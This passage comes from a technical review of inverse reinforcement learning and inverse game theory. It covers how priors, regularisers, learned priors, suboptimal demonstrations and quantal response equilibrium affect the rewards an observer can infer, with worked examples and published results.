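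Lin and colleagues' results suggest to them that the prior's covariance structure is more important than its mean. That is a fair summary for this game and these six priors, but part of the result follows from how they built the priors. The medium and strong means both put every shot at 0.5 and differ only in where they place the goals, while the error measure covers only shots. Moving from the medium to the strong mean could therefore do little to reduce the error, whereas the strong covariance contains information about shots directly.

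Neither the prior mean nor the covariance always matters more. If the prior mean equalled the true reward, it would satisfy every inequality, and the programme would return the true reward under any covariance. The strong covariance had the advantage here because it encoded more than 23,000 true equalities among the rewards, far more information than any of the means contained.

Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison in their paper on general-sum games, using almost the same priors. This time the observer did not know that the game was zero-sum and inferred a separate reward vector for each player. The observer assumed an adversarial equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which neither player can be hurt by a change in the other's play. Each setting had 5,000 rounds, many of which ended in a tie. The newcomer's share of the decided rounds, against an opponent who knew the true rewards,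 was:

| Mean | Covariance | Exchange rate 0.4 | Rate 1 | Rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 13% | 18% | 17% |
| Strong | Weak | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| Weak | Strong | 44% | 35% | 46% |
| Medium | Strong | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong | Strong | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The covariance again mattered more than the mean, as the researchers note, but a strong covariance was no longer enough by itself. With the weak mean, the newcomer fell to 35% at an exchange rate of 1, compared with 50% in the zero-sum version. The zero-sum assumption strongly constrains the rewards, and without it the observer seems to need a better mean, although the weak mean also changed slightly, from 0.8 to 0.5.

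When a player using the weakest prior faced an opponent who had learned from the same prior under the zero-sum assumption, neither scored at exchange rates of 0 and 1. This is consistent with both having learned to value keeping the ball.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

Both studies used hand-built priors, and a "strong" prior was one that contained true facts about the game. Neither study tested a prior that was confident and wrong, but the quadratic programme shows what one would do.

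Suppose the prior for the game Q again has a mean of 1 for matching actions and 0 for differing ones, but the observer is also certain that the two matching outcomes are worth the same, as are the two differing outcomes. The belief about matching outcomes is false, since their true payoffs are 2 and 1. Among the feasible matrices αQ + c, the two matching payoffs are equal only when α = 0, meaning the row player doesn't care about the outcome. If the observer expresses the certainty as perfect correlation and adds 0.0001 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as in the soccer studies, the estimate has α = 0.00025, compared with 0.37 for independent rewards with the same mean. All four estimated payoffs are then within 0.001 of one another.

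Because of a wrong belief about structure, the estimate retains almost none of the player's preferences. The calculation does not reveal the error, since the estimate satisfies the equilibrium conditions exactly and its prior density is only 22% below the maximum. A newcomer would still play this one-step game correctly, but in a game with many states would treat this part as if its outcome hardly mattered.

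The small constant on the diagonal has a technical purpose, but it also determines how firmly the observer holds to the assumed structure. If the observer adds 0.1 instead of 0.0001, α rises to 0.15.

In soccer, a wrong structure could also create preferences that do not exist. Suppose that a nearby defender made shots less likely to succeed, but the observer still assumed that only the shooter's square mattered. Players would shoot from a square when the defender was far away and hold back when the defender was close. The observer's model could not explain this by giving the shots different rewards without breaking the correlation between them. Changing one of the 100 tied shot rewards by 0.1 on its own lowers the log prior density by about 50, whereas changing the reward for every other action in a state by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.005. The programme would therefore leave the shot rewards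 tied and raise the reward for keeping the ball near a defender, and the observer would infer that players enjoy being close to defenders.

A wrong correlation is harder to notice than a poor mean. An error in the mean for one reward affects only that reward unless the observed play or a correlation spreads it to others, whereas a wrong correlation changes how the observer interprets evidence about every reward in the group.

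### Penalties and network designs that act as priors

Many methods have no explicit prior but add a penalty to their objective, which is often equivalent to using one. Under a Laplace prior, the density of each reward is proportional to exp(−β|r|), so maximising the posterior means maximising the log-likelihood minus β times the sum of the absolute rewards. This is the usual ℓ1, or sparsity, penalty, which favours explanations with few non-zero rewards. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier single-agent algorithms fit into the MAP framework in this way. Their later work, *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), extends the framework to demonstrators who make mistakes.

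A sparsity penalty works well when the true reward is sparse. In their general-sum paper, Lin and colleagues used such a penalty in two small grid games where players earned 1 for reaching home and nothing otherwise. When they assumed that the players had chosen the Nash equilibrium with the highest total value, they recovered the rewards with zero error. Their explanations for this include the strong prior information they supplied and the possibility of tuning the penalty. Someone observing real players doesn't know the true reward, so they can't tune the penalty against it. If the players also cared slightly about every step of the route, the same penalty would favour a reward that depended only on the destination.

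Another common device is a target for the variance of the rewards. A term like this is necessary when a method would otherwise accept the zero reward. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Wang and Klabjan, 2018), for example, minimises the gap between the demonstrators' performance and equilibrium performance, which a zero reward closes completely. A variance target excludes constant rewards and fixes the scale of the rewards, but not their sign. The four payoffs of αQ + c have a variance of 1.69α², so a target of 1 gives α = 0.77 or α = −0.77, and the observer still has to choose between the game and its sign-reversed version.

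With a neural network, the design of the network takes over part of the prior's role. *MA-UITD*, the method for recorded social behaviour, represents each agent's reward as

r_i(s) = Φ(s) · w_i,

where Φ(s) is a list of features that a network computes from the state, and w_i is a list of weights specific to agent i. All agents share the same features. During training, the method adjusts features and weights so that each recorded action has a higher long-run value than the alternatives, with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. If the features were fixed and the weights independent with variance σ², the covariance between the rewards of two states would be σ² Φ(s) · Φ(s′). States with similar features would then have rewards that move together, much as shots from the same square do under the strong covariance in soccer.

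The network's inputs restrict the reward even more, since the reward cannot depend on anything the network does not receive. In a simulated task where two agents cooperate to cover two landmarks, *MA-UITD* gave the reward network only the distances between agents and landmarks and between the two agents. The inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. In a competitive task where the network received positions instead, the correlations were 0.56 for one role and 0.85 for the other, and in a general-sum task they averaged 0.71. The tasks differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the inputs. The method did better than two other methods that received the same information.

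These tests used new episodes from the same demonstrators, so they mostly measured rewards in situations like those in the training data. The MA-UITD researchers warn that demonstrations provide little evidence about rewards outside the observed states. Estimates there depend largely on the penalties and on the kind of function the network tends to produce, and the researchers advise caution until further data support them. Similarly, some rewards in the quadratic programme stay at their prior values, but the network's reliance on its prior is harder to see because nobody has written down its prior values. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes a related difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning: translating real-world beliefs into a prior over network weights is nearly impossible, so researchers typically choose a simple Gaussian. A prior learned from other tasks performed better than both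 Gaussian and Laplace priors.

The effect of such choices is easiest to see in MA-UITD's application to real mice. Pairs of mice had to reach the same reward zone together, and in each pair one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. Because a mouse's reward could depend on almost anything, the researchers restricted it to a sum of three parts, based on the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, while the follower's rose strongly when the two were close. The difference between leaders and followers at short distance was statistically significant (P = 0.026), though there were only five pairs.

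Under this restriction, the inferred reward could not include heading, speed or recent success, so any influence they had on the mice would have to show up as an effect of position or distance. The task also gave the mice food only when both were in the same zone. A reward that sums separate parts cannot represent that condition exactly, but can approximate it partly by rewarding closeness. So the follower may value its partner's company, or it may have learned that staying near the leader brings food.

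### Learning the prior from other interactions

An observer can estimate the prior from many earlier interactions instead of writing it by hand. Work on this has grown around robots and cars that must predict other agents quickly. In *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn the prior from recorded play. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) still specifies its priors in advance, and uses them to regularise the inference when little data is available.

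In the main experiment, a robot car meets another car at an intersection and does not know whether it will turn left or go straight. The robot knows the form of both drivers' costs, and the only unknown is the other driver's goal, a point with two coordinates. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024) introduced the design, in which a neural network turns samples from a standard Gaussian into possible goals. A game solver computes the equilibrium trajectories for each goal, and training adjusts the network until these trajectories resemble the recorded ones. The recordings need not include the drivers' true goals. A second network learns to produce the posterior from a short stretch of observed driving.

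Jain and colleagues trained the system on 560 simulated interactions and tested it in 1,500 more. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal. For the trials in which the other car turned left, the collision rates were:

| How the robot used the prior and the observations | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
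| Full posterior, planning for several possible goals | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal in the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, without a prior | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, search started from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Goal drawn from the prior, ignoring observations | 17.83% | 7.59% |

When the other car arrived first, using only the observations was about as dangerous as using only the prior, and combining them almost eliminated collisions. Starting the maximum-likelihood search from a goal drawn from the prior barely helped, because the prior then affected only the starting point. Before the other car enters the intersection, almost every goal explains its motion equally well, so maximum likelihood returns a more or less arbitrary goal, and the robot acts as if that goal were certain.

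In a second experiment, two cars drive in a single lane and an observer infers the rear driver's preferred speed. Preferred speeds cluster around 6 and 14 metres per second. If the front car is fast, the rear car drives at the speed its driver wants, and the posterior is narrow and correct. If the front car blocks it, the rear car's behaviour is uninformative, so the posterior stays close to the prior, broad and with two peaks. The system learned these two peaks without ever seeing a driver's true preference, because nothing blocked the rear car in other recordings.

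A learned prior can thus fill a gap in one situation with evidence from others, but only if those situations reveal the same preferences. For example, in a population where some pairs play Q and others play its mirror image −Q, every recording of equilibrium play would look the same, so the proportion of each game in the learned prior would depend on the network's starting point and design.

Jain and colleagues also drew their test cases from the same distribution as the training data, so their results do not show what happens when the population changes. One of their experiments, which added camera images and a rule that trucks never turn left, suggests why such a change could be dangerous. A system trained with the images recognised immediately that a truck would go straight, and it avoided unnecessary steering. Had a truck turned left, the same system would have started nearly certain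 of the wrong goal. If its prior gave that turn a probability of 1 in 1,000, the truck's movements would have to favour a left turn by about 1,000 to 1 before the two goals became equally likely, and there may not be time for that at an intersection.

*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) uses a partial safeguard in ordinary reinforcement learning called "prior widening", which enlarges a covariance learned from a limited number of tasks to allow for errors in it. In the quadratic programme, adding a larger constant to the diagonal has a similar effect, so the evidence can more easily override a mistaken correlation. Widening does not help with rewards that the observed play leaves unconstrained, because there is no evidence to correct the prior.

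## Learning from play that falls short of equilibrium

The equilibrium inequalities assume that every observed action is part of an exact equilibrium. Real players make mistakes, so an observer who keeps this assumption has to find rewards that make the mistakes optimal too.

### Mistakes under exact constraints

In the game Q, with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1 to the row player, both players should choose their first action with probability 2/5. Suppose the row player chooses it half the time instead, while the column player plays correctly. The following zero-sum game fits their play exactly:

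| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 1.5 | −1 |
| Row plays second action | −1.5 | 1 |

The observer has explained the mistake by changing two payoffs. A newcomer who took over as the row player and relied on these payoffs would repeat the mistake. In the true game, an opponent could then hold the newcomer to an average payoff of 0 instead of 1/5.

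The observer might also have a record of a second pair, who play the same game correctly. If both records are equilibria of one game, the column player must be indifferent both when the row player chooses the first action 40% of the time and when the row player chooses it 50% of the time. This is possible only if the column player's choice never affects the payoffs. The row player's indifference then implies that the row player's choice doesn't affect them either, so the payoffs must be constant.

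Which of these happens depends on how flexible the reward is. With a separate reward for every joint action, the observer can often fit the mistakes. If the reward depends only on the state or on a few features, or must fit several records at once, constant rewards may be nearly the only ones that work.

One remedy is to require only an approximate equilibrium, which Barbara and colleagues define as a pair of strategies where neither player could gain more than a tolerance α by deviating alone. If a player uses a poor action with probability π and the best action otherwise, the average loss is π times how much worse the poor action is than the best, so that difference can be as large as α/π. With a tolerance of 0.01, an action used 1% of the time can be worse than the best by up to 1, and an action used 10% of the time by up to 0.1. Exact equilibrium would require both differences to be zero.

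### Facing an equilibrium opponent

In *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Wang and Klabjan look for the reward that makes the demonstrators' gap as small as possible, rather than fixing a tolerance in advance. Their method is for two-player zero-sum games in which player 1's reward R(s) depends only on the state.

For a candidate reward R, let f\* and g\* be the two players' equilibrium policies, and let fᴱ and gᴱ be the demonstrators' policies. Writing v for player 1's value,

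v(f\*, gᴱ) ≥ v(f\*, g\*) ≥ v(fᴱ, g\*).

The first difference is what player 2's demonstrator loses by not playing the equilibrium policy, and the second is what player 1's demonstrator loses. When we add them, the equilibrium value in the middle cancels, which leaves the objective:

minimise over R the average over states of v(f\*, gᴱ) − v(fᴱ, g\*).

Each demonstrator is thus compared with an equilibrium player as if both had faced an equilibrium opponent instead of the demonstrator's actual one, so a weak opponent cannot make the demonstrator look better than it is.

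However, this measure misses some mistakes. In the game Q, the column player's equilibrium strategy makes the row player indifferent between actions, so a row player who always chooses the first action still gets 1/5 and has a gap of zero. But a column player who noticed this could switch to the second action and reduce the row player's payoff to −1. In any one-step game whose equilibrium mixes over all actions, every possible demonstration has a gap of zero, so the objective cannot distinguish between such games.

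The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. **Policy step.** Neural networks represent both players' policies, and the algorithm trains them towards equilibrium under the current reward. To improve player 1's policy, it spends 90 of every 100 iterations training an opponent to beat that policy and the other 10 adjusting the policy in response. It trains player 2's policy separately in the same way. If the policies were tables instead of networks, this search would have no local optima to get stuck in, as Wang and Klabjan prove.
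2. **Reward step.** Every 1,000 iterations, the algorithm checks whether the policies are close enough to equilibrium. If they are, it updates the reward 20 times. For each update it draws states and actions from the demonstrations, lets one demonstrator make the recorded move, and has the equilibrium policies play on for 50 steps. It then changes the reward to make the demonstrators' moves less costly.

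The demonstrators make only the first move because the observer does not know what they would do in states outside the record. Wang and Klabjan reason that limiting the loss from each move also limits the loss from a long series of moves.

To exclude the zero reward, which would close the gap completely, the reward step also includes a regulariser:

φ(R) = 0.25 × ( cov(R, D̄) + |mean of R| + |variance of R − 5| ).

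Here D̄ is the average distance between the players in the experiment described below. The variance target excludes the zero reward but does not determine the reward's sign. The covariance term determines the sign by favouring rewards that fall as distance grows, and the mean term stops the reward from drifting.

### The chasing game

Wang and Klabjan tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid where one side controls two predators and the other controls two prey. Each player can move one square or stay, and several players can share a square. The positions of the four players give 25⁴ = 390,625 states, and each side has 25 joint actions. Prey are never captured. The predators' reward depends on the distance from each prey to its nearest predator. It is minus the larger of these two distances, so the predators do badly if both chase the same prey.

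To make the demonstrations, the researchers first trained near-equilibrium policies on the true reward. They then changed each player's action with a probability of 5, 10 or 20%, either turning a move 90 degrees to one side or replacing a decision to stay with a random move. At 20%, all four players acted as intended in only 41% of steps. Each set of demonstrations had 32,000 sequences of ten steps.

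They compared their method with adapted versions of Lin and colleagues' Bayesian method and Reddy and colleagues' decentralised method, using the same regulariser for all three. The table's last two columns show how much worse the recovered policies did than equilibrium policies, under the true reward and against equilibrium opponents.

| Moves deflected | Method | Correlation with true reward | Predators' loss | Prey's loss |
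|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wang and Klabjan | 0.65 | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| 5% | Bayesian | 0.28 | 24.1% | 33.5% |
| 5% | Decentralised | −0.31 | 197.0% | 38.9% |
| 10% | Wang and Klabjan | 0.68 | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| 10% | Bayesian | −0.02 | 44.3% | 33.5% |
| 10% | Decentralised | −0.15 | 100.0% | 41.9% |
| 20% | Wang and Klabjan | 0.66 | 13.3% | 9.3% |
| 20% | Bayesian | 0.12 | 68.5% | 33.0% |
| 20% | Decentralised | 0.11 | 200.1% | 40.9% |

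More noise hardly changed the correlation or the predators' play, though the prey's loss doubled from a low level. The noise did shrink the range of the recovered rewards. The gap is measured in units of reward, so halving every reward halves the amount each mistake adds to the gap. When the demonstrators make more mistakes, a smaller scale reduces the gap by more, and this probably offsets part of the variance target's effect. Play suffered so little because the equilibria do not depend on the scale.

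The scale of the inferred reward is therefore a poor guide to how much the players care about the outcome. This would matter to anyone who combined the inferred reward with another, such as a penalty for energy use, or used it to predict noisy players, whose choices depend on the size of payoff differences.

### How robust the method is

The abstract of the published version says that the method succeeds "regardless of the quality" of the demonstrations. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the mistakes in it were independent of one another and equally likely to go left or right, and at least 80% of each player's moves were as intended. If both predators had habitually chased the same prey, more data would only have confirmed the habit, and a reward that made it look sensible would have had a small gap. People's errors are often systematic in this way. The demonstrators' underlying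 policies were also trained with the algorithm that the method uses in its policy step, so the observer's model of good play matched theirs unusually well.

The regulariser also accounted for much of the match between the recovered and true rewards. Wang and Klabjan adapted it from the strong-covariance prior in the soccer studies, and before the main training they fitted the reward to the regulariser alone for 5,000 iterations. The regulariser uses the average of the four predator-prey distances, whereas the true reward depends on only one of them in any given state. The average and the true reward are still closely related, with a correlation of about 0.75 if all positions are equally likely and we treat the four distances as independent. Under those assumptions, a reward that followed only the average distance would have matched the true reward at least as well as the recovered rewards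 did.

The recovered policies are better evidence that the method learned from the demonstrations. Wang and Klabjan looked at the policies after 20,000 iterations, when the reward had barely changed from its initial state. The prey settled in opposite corners and the predators stayed on the diagonal between them, which makes sense if the reward depends on average distance. These policies did much worse in the true game than the final ones, in which the predators split up to chase different prey.

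The comparison with the other methods is harder to interpret. The Bayesian method would have needed 19,531,250 inequalities for 390,625 unknown rewards, so the researchers sampled the inequalities and replaced them with penalties of fixed strength. They also had it learn long-run values first and then derive the rewards from them. They limited the number of rounds in the decentralised method and compared the demonstrators with one earlier policy at a time, but it still took more than three times as long as the others.

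Both adapted methods produced prey that did worse than random prey, and the decentralised method's predators also did worse than random ones at two of the three noise levels. By the researchers' figures, random predators do about 102% worse than equilibrium predators in this game, and random prey about 27% worse. Wang and Klabjan blame the Bayesian method's failure partly on its strict optimality constraints, and the growing loss of its predators fits that explanation. But they did not test the adapted methods on perfect demonstrations, which would have shown whether those methods could solve the game at all.

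### Declaring how large each gap is

If the observer has some idea of how skilled the demonstrators are, their mistakes can even be informative. The theory for this assumes a single-agent setting, in which several demonstrators perform the same task separately without affecting one another.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, consider one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some test drivers. For each weaker expert i, the observer knows a number ξᵢ and keeps only rewards under which that expert's value is within ξᵢ of the optimum from every starting state.

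The optimal expert's choices show that an unused action is no better than the chosen one, but not how much worse it is. If a weaker expert uses that action, the declared gap ξ between the two experts' performance limits how much worse it can be. In an example with two states, the optimal expert chooses A₁ in the first state, the weaker one chooses A₂, and both behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert's choice implies r(A₁) ≥ r(A₂), and the weaker expert's choice implies r(A₁) − r(A₂) ≤ ξ. In general, an action's shortfall is at most ξ divided by how often the weaker expert uses it, with later uses discounted. A second expert adds nothing if it behaves exactly like the optimal one or if its declared gap is as large as the greatest possible loss.

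Using the extra experts also requires more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed can grow sharply when the declared gaps are small and the weaker experts rarely take some of their actions.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the optimal expert altogether. Each demonstrator k has a declared gap εₖ, and the feasible set is

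{ R : (best possible return under R) − (return of demonstrator k under R) ≤ εₖ for every k }.

A return here is the average reward, weighted by how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Scaling down the rewards would shrink every gap, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all pairs.

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would give the new demonstrator a larger gap than the declared one. This happens most easily when the new demonstrator has a small declared gap and behaves in ways that no earlier demonstrator has.

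Suppose a task has two junctions, each taking up half of the time and offering one right and one wrong choice. The true reward is 1/2 for each right choice and 0 for each wrong one, so the best return is 1/2. Demonstrator A is right at the first junction and wrong at the second, and demonstrator B is the reverse. Both have a return of 1/4, which leaves a gap of 1/4 from the best return.

If the observer declares these gaps correctly, the true reward is feasible, but so is the reversed reward, which gives 1/2 for each *wrong* choice. Both are feasible because A and B each make one right choice and one wrong choice under either reward. If a demonstrator made the right choice more than half the time and the observer declared its gap correctly, the observer could rule out the reversed reward.

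Kim and colleagues prove two results about when the remaining rewards are good. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to be close to optimal. The second allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's constraint must be tight enough to exclude it. A and B do not meet the second condition.

The researchers choose a single reward from the set by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy that they know or assume to be worse, and selecting the reward that best separates the two. In the example, using a baseline that is wrong at both junctions selects the true reward exactly. A baseline that chooses at random would not help, because its average behaviour is the same as that of A and B together.

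### What happens when a declared gap is wrong

Overstating a gap leaves more rewards in the set than necessary. Understating it can remove the true reward, and more data cannot restore it because new demonstrators only remove rewards.

In the two-junction example, suppose the observer declares a gap of 0.2 for both demonstrators instead of 0.25. With the same baseline, the inferred reward then makes the right choice better by only 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the observer declares both gaps to be 0, only rewards that make both choices equally good remain, just as exact equilibrium constraints left only constants for the two pairs playing Q. If the observer mistakes only A for an expert, it treats A's error at the second junction as evidence about the goal, and the reward must make the wrong choice there at least as good as the right one.

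Checking whether the feasible set is empty does not reveal this, because a constant reward gives every demonstrator a gap of zero and so satisfies any declared gaps. When the gaps are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and lowering them while checking performance on held-out data. That requires some other way of judging performance, and they leave better methods for choosing the gaps to future work.

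In their own experiments, they declared a gap of 0.1 for every demonstrator, regardless of skill. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The loss stayed at about 0.55 with a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations by assuming that better actions are more likely.

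In a likelihood, every demonstrator adds evidence, so enough poor ones can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues construct a choice between two actions where this happens even though one demonstrator is almost perfect. But in a feasible set, a poor demonstrator with a large declared gap hardly restricts the reward, and adding a thousand more like it doesn't restrict the reward any further.

They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

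### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

The observer can also try to infer the gaps instead of declaring them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) introduces IRLEED, which assumes that demonstrator i has a bias εᵢ and a limited precision βᵢ. The bias means the demonstrator pursues θ + εᵢ instead of the true reward θ, and the limited precision makes the choices noisy. IRLEED estimates θ together with every demonstrator's bias and precision, and gives more precise demonstrators more influence on the estimate of θ.

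Standard maximum-entropy methods treat all the data as coming from one expert and can do no better than the average demonstrator. In simulated grids with five demonstrators of varying quality, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average. It could also use data that was nearly useless by itself. In the Atari game Qbert, a policy scored 8,049 when learned from a simulated expert, 1,087 when learned from recordings of human players, and 9,336 when learned from both. The human recordings differed from the simulator in their colours and timing, so the low score does not mean the people played badly.

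The likelihood depends on θ and εᵢ only through their sum. Adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from every bias leaves the fit unchanged, so the data cannot separate the true reward from a bias that all demonstrators share. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore give no guarantee of recovering the true reward. They penalise large biases, which stops the method from explaining all behaviour through individual biases but assigns any shared bias to θ. In their grid experiments the biases were random with an average of zero, so they tended to cancel out, whereas biases from a shared misconception would not.

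### If the demonstrators played one another

These single-agent results apply to a game if all demonstrators face the same opponents with fixed policies, because the demonstrators then face the same induced decision process.

A player's gap can change when the opponents differ or adapt. A row player who always chooses the first action in Q has no gap against a column player who does the same. Against a column player who always chooses the second action, the row player gets −1 but could have had 1, so the gap is 2. An observer who declared a gap of 0 after the first match would exclude the true payoffs after seeing the second. The best possible return also changes with the opponent, so the proof that a good mixture of demonstrators is enough no longer works.

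The approximate equilibrium of Barbara and colleagues suggests a way to extend the idea. For each recorded group of players, the observer would state how much any of them could have gained by deviating while the others continued as before. If the policies are known, these conditions are still linear in the payoffs, so the observer could intersect the sets of payoffs that satisfy them across different groups playing the same game. But the stated gains would have to describe each player in that particular group, and a general skill rating would not provide them.

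Reproducing the demonstrators' behaviour also guarantees less in a game than it does for a single agent. A single agent's policy that visits every state and action as often as the expert does earns the same return under any reward, so it has the same gap. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) adapts an example by Tang and colleagues in which two players share a reward and the experts are in equilibrium. The learned policies differ from the experts' in only one state and visit every state and action equally often, but a player could gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating from the learned policies. Whether a player gains by deviating depends on how the others respond, and the demonstrations may never include that response.

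## Noisy play when the level of rationality is unknown

A tolerance or a declared gap limits the total reward that players lose through mistakes, but treats every pattern of mistakes within that limit alike. A model of noisy play is more specific because it assumes that players make mistakes less often when they would lose more reward, so the frequency of a mistake is evidence of how much reward it loses. But the observer has to know or infer how noisy the players are.

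### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the standard model of such play, the quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Its players expect their opponents to be noisy too. In the usual logit version, a player whose action a has expected payoff u(a) chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(u(a′)/τ),

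where τ is the temperature. Many papers use its inverse, λ = 1/τ, and call it the rationality parameter. The expected payoffs depend on the opponents' play, so each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's. A QRE is a set of policies at which all these equations hold together. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that one always exists. They also show that logit QREs approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, which for almost every game gives a way to single out one of them.

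In the game Q, with payoffs 2, −1, −1 and 1 to the row player, Nash play has both players choosing their first action with probability 2/5. Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of choosing it in noisy play. The row player's first action earns 5q − 2 more than its second, and the column player's first action costs the column player 5p − 2 more than its second. The equilibrium conditions are therefore

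log(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 2)/τ and log(q/(1 − q)) = −(5p − 2)/τ.

At temperature 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.489 and q ≈ 0.391. Noise moves the row player's p from 0.4 towards 0.5. It also pushes the column player's q towards 0.5, but the column player wants the actions to differ, so it responds to the row player's shift by using its first action less. These two effects on q almost cancel.

In the mirror-image game −Q, the column player wants to match instead, and the two probabilities swap. Nash play is identical in Q and −Q, but in noisy play the player who wants to match chooses the first action more often, so an observer who knows the game is one of the two can tell which.

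The difference is easiest to see at moderate temperatures. The last column below gives the number of rounds after which the expected difference between the two players' frequencies is twice its standard error.

| Temperature | Row plays first action | Column plays first action | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | About 7,400 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | About 200 |
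| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 | About 3,300 |

Nearly rational players behave almost identically in the two games, while very noisy players hardly respond to payoffs at all.

### Recovering payoffs with logarithms

Finding a QRE from known payoffs means solving nonlinear equations. The inverse problem is easier. Liao and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities, which cancels the sum in the logit formula. For a zero-sum game with row policy μ and column policy ν, this gives

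Σ_b ν(b) [Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)] = τ log(μ(a)/μ(1)) for every row action a other than 1,

Σ_a μ(a) [Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)] = −τ log(ν(b)/ν(1)) for every column action b other than 1.

Once the observer has estimated the policies from recorded frequencies, the payoffs are the only unknowns, and the equations are linear in them. Ordinary least squares then finds the payoffs if the temperature is known and there are enough independent equations.

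A 2×2 game supplies two equations, so suppose the observer knows that both mismatched outcomes are worth the same. Adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing, so the observer can set the mismatches to 0 and look for θ₁, the payoff when both players choose their first action, and θ₂, the payoff when both choose their second. Adding 1 to every entry of Q shows that the true values are 3 and 2. The noisy play at temperature 1 gives

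0.391 θ₁ − 0.609 θ₂ = −0.045 τ,

0.489 θ₁ − 0.511 θ₂ = 0.443 τ.

With τ = 1, the solution is 3 and 2, up to rounding.

An observer who wrongly assumed Nash play would put zeros on the right-hand sides. The only solution would then be θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, a game with nothing at stake. If the observer instead let all four payoffs vary, some games would fit the play exactly. To compare them with Q, fix the bottom-right payoff at 1 and make the two matching payoffs exceed the two mismatched ones by 5 in total, as they do in Q. The inferred game is:

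| | Column plays first action | Column plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays first action | 1.60 | −0.95 |
| Row plays second action | −1.44 | 1 |

In the true game, the two mismatches are equally bad for the row player, but the observer has mistaken the row player's noise for a particular dislike of one of them. A newcomer who played the row player's minimax strategy for the inferred payoffs would choose the first action 48.9% of the time, and could guarantee only about 0.02 per round in the true game instead of 0.2.

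### Only the ratio of payoffs to temperature is observable

The solution above used τ = 1. With τ = 10, the same two equations would have given payoffs of 30 and 20. In general, multiplying all payoffs and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* describes this as being unable to distinguish very rational players in a low-stakes game from very irrational players in a high-stakes one. More data do not resolve this ambiguity, but the sign of the payoffs can still be recovered because a temperature cannot be negative.

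The single-agent likelihood of Ramachandran and Amir has the same property, since its α multiplies the reward. The data can sharpen an observer's beliefs about the ratio of payoffs to temperature. But for a given ratio, the play doesn't change the observer's beliefs about k, which come entirely from the prior.

A newcomer who wants to play well against the same noisy opponent in the same game needs only the ratio of payoffs to temperature, which determines how the opponent will respond. The separate values matter when someone adds a payoff of known size. For example, Q at temperature 1 and 10Q at temperature 10 fit the original play equally well, but they lead to different predictions if the row player is fined 1 whenever it chooses its first action. Its probability of choosing that action falls from 0.489 to 0.391 if the game was Q at temperature 1, but only to 0.479 if it was 10Q at temperature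 10.

### Normalising the payoffs

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the payoffs and the temperature together by assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known. It represents each payoff as a weighted sum of known features, Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ. The logarithmic equations then take the form

X θ = τ y,

where the matrix X depends on the features and the observed policies, and y contains the logarithms of the probability ratios. The normalisation fixes the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖ = C. The estimation has four steps:

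1. Estimate both players' policies from how often they chose each action.
2. Build X and y from these estimates.
3. Find the vector w that best solves Xw = y by least squares. This estimates θ/τ.
4. Set the temperature to C/‖w‖ and the weights to that temperature times w.

In the example, w = (3, 2), whose length is √13 ≈ 3.61. An observer who knows that C = √13 recovers the temperature of 1. An observer who sets C = 1 by convention gets a temperature of 0.28 and payoffs of 0.83 and 0.55, which still have the correct ratio of 3 to 2.

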